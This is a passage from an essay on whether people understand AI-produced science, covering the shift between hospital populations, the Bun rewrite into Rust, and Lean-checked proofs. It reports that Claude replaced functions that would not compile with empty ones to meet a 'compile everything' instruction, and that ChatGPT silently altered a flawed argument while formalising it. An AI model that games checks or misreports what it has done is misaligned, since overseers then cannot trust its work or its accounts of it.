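This reasoning depends on later cases coming from the same pool as the earlier ones. Suppose a system is right about 95 percent of patients with a common form of a disease and 60 percent of those with a rare form. In a hospital where 2 percent of patients have the rare form, it would be right 94.3 percent of the time. At a specialist clinic where 40 percent have it, it would be right only 81 percent.

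There may be no one who knows in advance which differences matter. In 2018, researchers in New York reported that neural networks they had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. One network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than another, a network could score higher by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

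AlphaFold's tests have a similar limit. CASP can use only proteins whose structures someone has determined, and these tend to have stable shapes. A high CASP score is good evidence about other compact proteins, but weaker evidence about floppy or shape-changing ones. The neural weather models trained without strong hurricanes failed on them for a similar reason.

Understanding an instrument is most useful when the conditions of its use change. Someone who knew which features of an X-ray a network used could say whether a new scanner would change them. Without that knowledge, the hospital has to realise that the network needs testing again with the new scanner, and then test it.

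The four positions also differ over who has to prove what before scientists accept a result:

| Position | Who has the burden of proof | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Koskinen | Scientists who present the result | Somebody who understands the system can answer for it |
| Peters | The developers | They have designed, tested and monitored the system properly, and can explain its results faithfully enough |
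| Ortmann | Scientists who rely on the system | Trustworthy researchers have tested it in the relevant context |
| *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* | Anyone who doubts a system that science has adopted | There is some reason to think that scientists' confidence in it is misplaced |

Ortmann's standard is the most reasonable of these, because it requires evidence that people can get, and success in one context doesn't automatically count in another. AlphaFold2 has met this standard for compact proteins, so anyone who objects to using it for those should say what is wrong with the tests. A chemist who wants to design a drug for a protein that switches between two shapes can't cite the same scores, and would need new tests or an experiment on the protein itself.

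## Software and proofs that no person has read

A programmer or mathematician could follow an AI-written program or proof one step at a time, whereas nobody can find out how AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape just by reading its weights. But AI systems now write programs and proofs faster than people can read them, so people may not understand a particular program or proof simply because nobody has read it.

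### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important thing programmers produce is a theory in their own heads, rather than the program's text or its documentation. He used "theory" to mean the ability to explain how a program relates to the activities it is supposed to help with, say why each part is the way it is, and see how best to change it when somebody wants something new.

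One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers, who wanted to extend it, received the annotated code, the design documents and advice from the group that wrote it. Even so, they several times proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested small changes that fitted the structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without this help, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

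Naur went too far in concluding that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that a new team can't recover the theory from the documents alone. Barr's team worked out, largely by reading other people's code, what would happen if one of the Camry's software tasks stopped. But they probably couldn't learn from the code why Toyota's programmers had put so many fail-safes in that one task.

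When an AI system writes a program, there may never have been a team that had the theory of it. Isham objected to Hochstein that somebody once knew each part, but a program written by an AI system can have parts that no person has ever known. The system may be able to explain what it wrote, but this helps people only if someone asks for the explanation and checks it.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure doesn't show how much of that code people read. There is some evidence that people learn less when AI writes code for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete short tasks with an unfamiliar code library. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent and those without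 one averaged 67 percent. The gap might be smaller for programmers who already know the code well.

### Moving Bun to another language

Jarred Sumner knew his program, Bun, very well before Claude rewrote it. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that makes programmers release memory themselves. Forgetting to release memory, or releasing it twice, caused many of Bun's bugs. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes.

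*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved 535,496 lines of Bun's code from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, with about 64 copies running at once at the peak. The new version added just over a million lines and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

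He couldn't read a million lines in that time, so he relied mainly on other checks:

- Bun's existing tests were in a third language and could run unchanged. They check Bun's behaviour at more than a million points.
- For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes. They saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning.
- Sumner compared parts of the two versions himself, and made sure the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies.

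At one point he asked Claude to get everything to compile, and it replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. He changed the instructions rather than correcting the code by hand. He merged the new version once every test passed, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of the change in his own copy of Claude Code.

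Claude translated the code almost line by line, so Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig also understands the Rust. In Naur's terms, the team should have kept its theory of the program. This is mostly plausible, but the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig version did some necessary work inside a check. Zig does that work in every build, but the similar Rust check is removed from the build that users get, so the work was no longer done there. A programmer who knew the Zig code could have confidently misread the Rust line.

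A person reading the code would have caught another of the faults. The part that stores long file names had the number 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment marking it as a placeholder. All the tests passed, but the change cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more.

So Sumner's team probably understands most of the new Bun, but can't be sure which parts it doesn't understand. The problem is worse for a program that AI writes from scratch, because there is no older version that anybody understood.

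### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued about unread work since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest regions.
2. That map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions.
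3. For each arrangement, if a map containing it needs five colours, then so does some map with fewer regions.
4. This contradicts the first step, so no map needs five colours.

A computer took about 1,200 hours to check the third step, and nobody could realistically repeat that by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that computer-assisted proofs changed what mathematical knowledge is. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof, which means going through it and seeing that it works. Now they had to rely on what a machine had done, much as physicists rely on an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who come to trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

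Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof, so using a computer is just a new way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always trusted calculations partly because of experience. Anyone who cites part of the classification of finite simple groups likewise relies on colleagues, who sometimes make mistakes.

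People understood the computer's part of the four-colour proof better than its length suggests. Appel and Haken knew what the program was checking and why it mattered, and the cases were so repetitive that someone who had followed a few dozen would have learned little from the rest. When an AI system finds a proof by itself, though, all the ideas may be in the part nobody has read.

### What Lean guarantees

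In 2005, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier verified the whole four-colour proof with a proof checker called Coq. The proof checker that mathematicians discuss most today is Lean. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean breaks the argument into steps so small that a fairly short program, the kernel, can test each one against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts a proof that has no gaps or extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms wherever the proof came from, barring a fault in the kernel or the computer. The kernel's check is much stronger evidence than a good track record like AlphaFold's, because it applies to the particular theorem.

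But the formal statement may not match what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose a translator writes that, for every number n, there are primes p and q larger than n that differ by at most two, but forgets to require that p and q be different. Choosing the same prime twice satisfies this statement, so it follows easily from Euclid's discovery that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept that proof, and nobody would notice the mistake without reading the statement.

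A Lean proof also doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to put a faulty argument into Lean. The argument was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². But at x = 0 the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. ChatGPT silently corrected the factors to (x − 1)²(x + 1) and produced a valid Lean proof, which was no evidence for the original argument.

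Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether equations for fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five because it uses a different infinite series. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and doesn't prove the paper's version. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

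Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could translate every mathematical text faithfully. This limit applies to general methods and doesn't put any particular proof beyond human understanding. People can still compare an individual paper with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

A proof can be checked without helping people understand why the theorem is true. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September, Anthropic's AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and about 13 million lines. Specialists already understood a proof of the theorem, so nobody needs to read those lines to learn why it holds. In November, Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. A checker can rule out a gap like the one Gorenstein missed, but it can't replace the specialists who are retiring.

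### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counts differently. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

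OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error.

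Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Mathematicians deciding whether to believe an unchecked proof would then know more about the model's record.

Even a correct paper can be hard to learn from. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proofs at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant and one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

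Experts have gone further with a later result from OpenAI, a proof meant to show that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November, five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the proof said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. If they compared the statements correctly, they have excellent reason to believe the result, but they still lack at least some understanding of why it holds.

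This makes it easier for a company to answer for a result it can't explain. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that an OpenAI model had generated the arguments but that the company took responsibility for the proofs being correct. A company can do that responsibly if it has a Lean proof and a carefully checked statement. Koskinen's worry about opaque instruments is much less pressing here, even though nobody understands the model that found the proof.

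### The cost of reading

When nobody understands a system, several people can divide the work of understanding it if each reads a part and someone works out how the parts combine. Programs and proofs often suit this because modules have interfaces and each step of a long proof ends in a stated result. Sumner split the new Bun into about 100 packages, and by July it had about 780,000 lines of Rust. If an engineer can review 300 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 2,600 hours, or six and a half weeks for a team of ten. At $100 an hour, it would cost $260,000, more than it cost to have Claude write the code.

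The team would also have to keep up with changes. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and it would take 260 engineers to read new code at that rate. A company that wants its staff to understand its software may have to have AI write code more slowly than it can.

Proofs don't usually change once they are right, but they take longer to read. At one week per manuscript, a specialist would need about 15 working years to read all 722. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce, which is probably less than a specialist earns in a week. A week might not be enough, because someone can agree with every line of a proof and still be unable to say where it would fail if one of its assumptions changed.

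OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding the most important results, but much of the work depends on volunteers. In late October the company published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are studying the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT. They aren't being paid, and they have asked how the field should reward people who check and explain AI results. Hundreds of papers assume that the hypothesis is true, so this disproof is a sensible one to read first.
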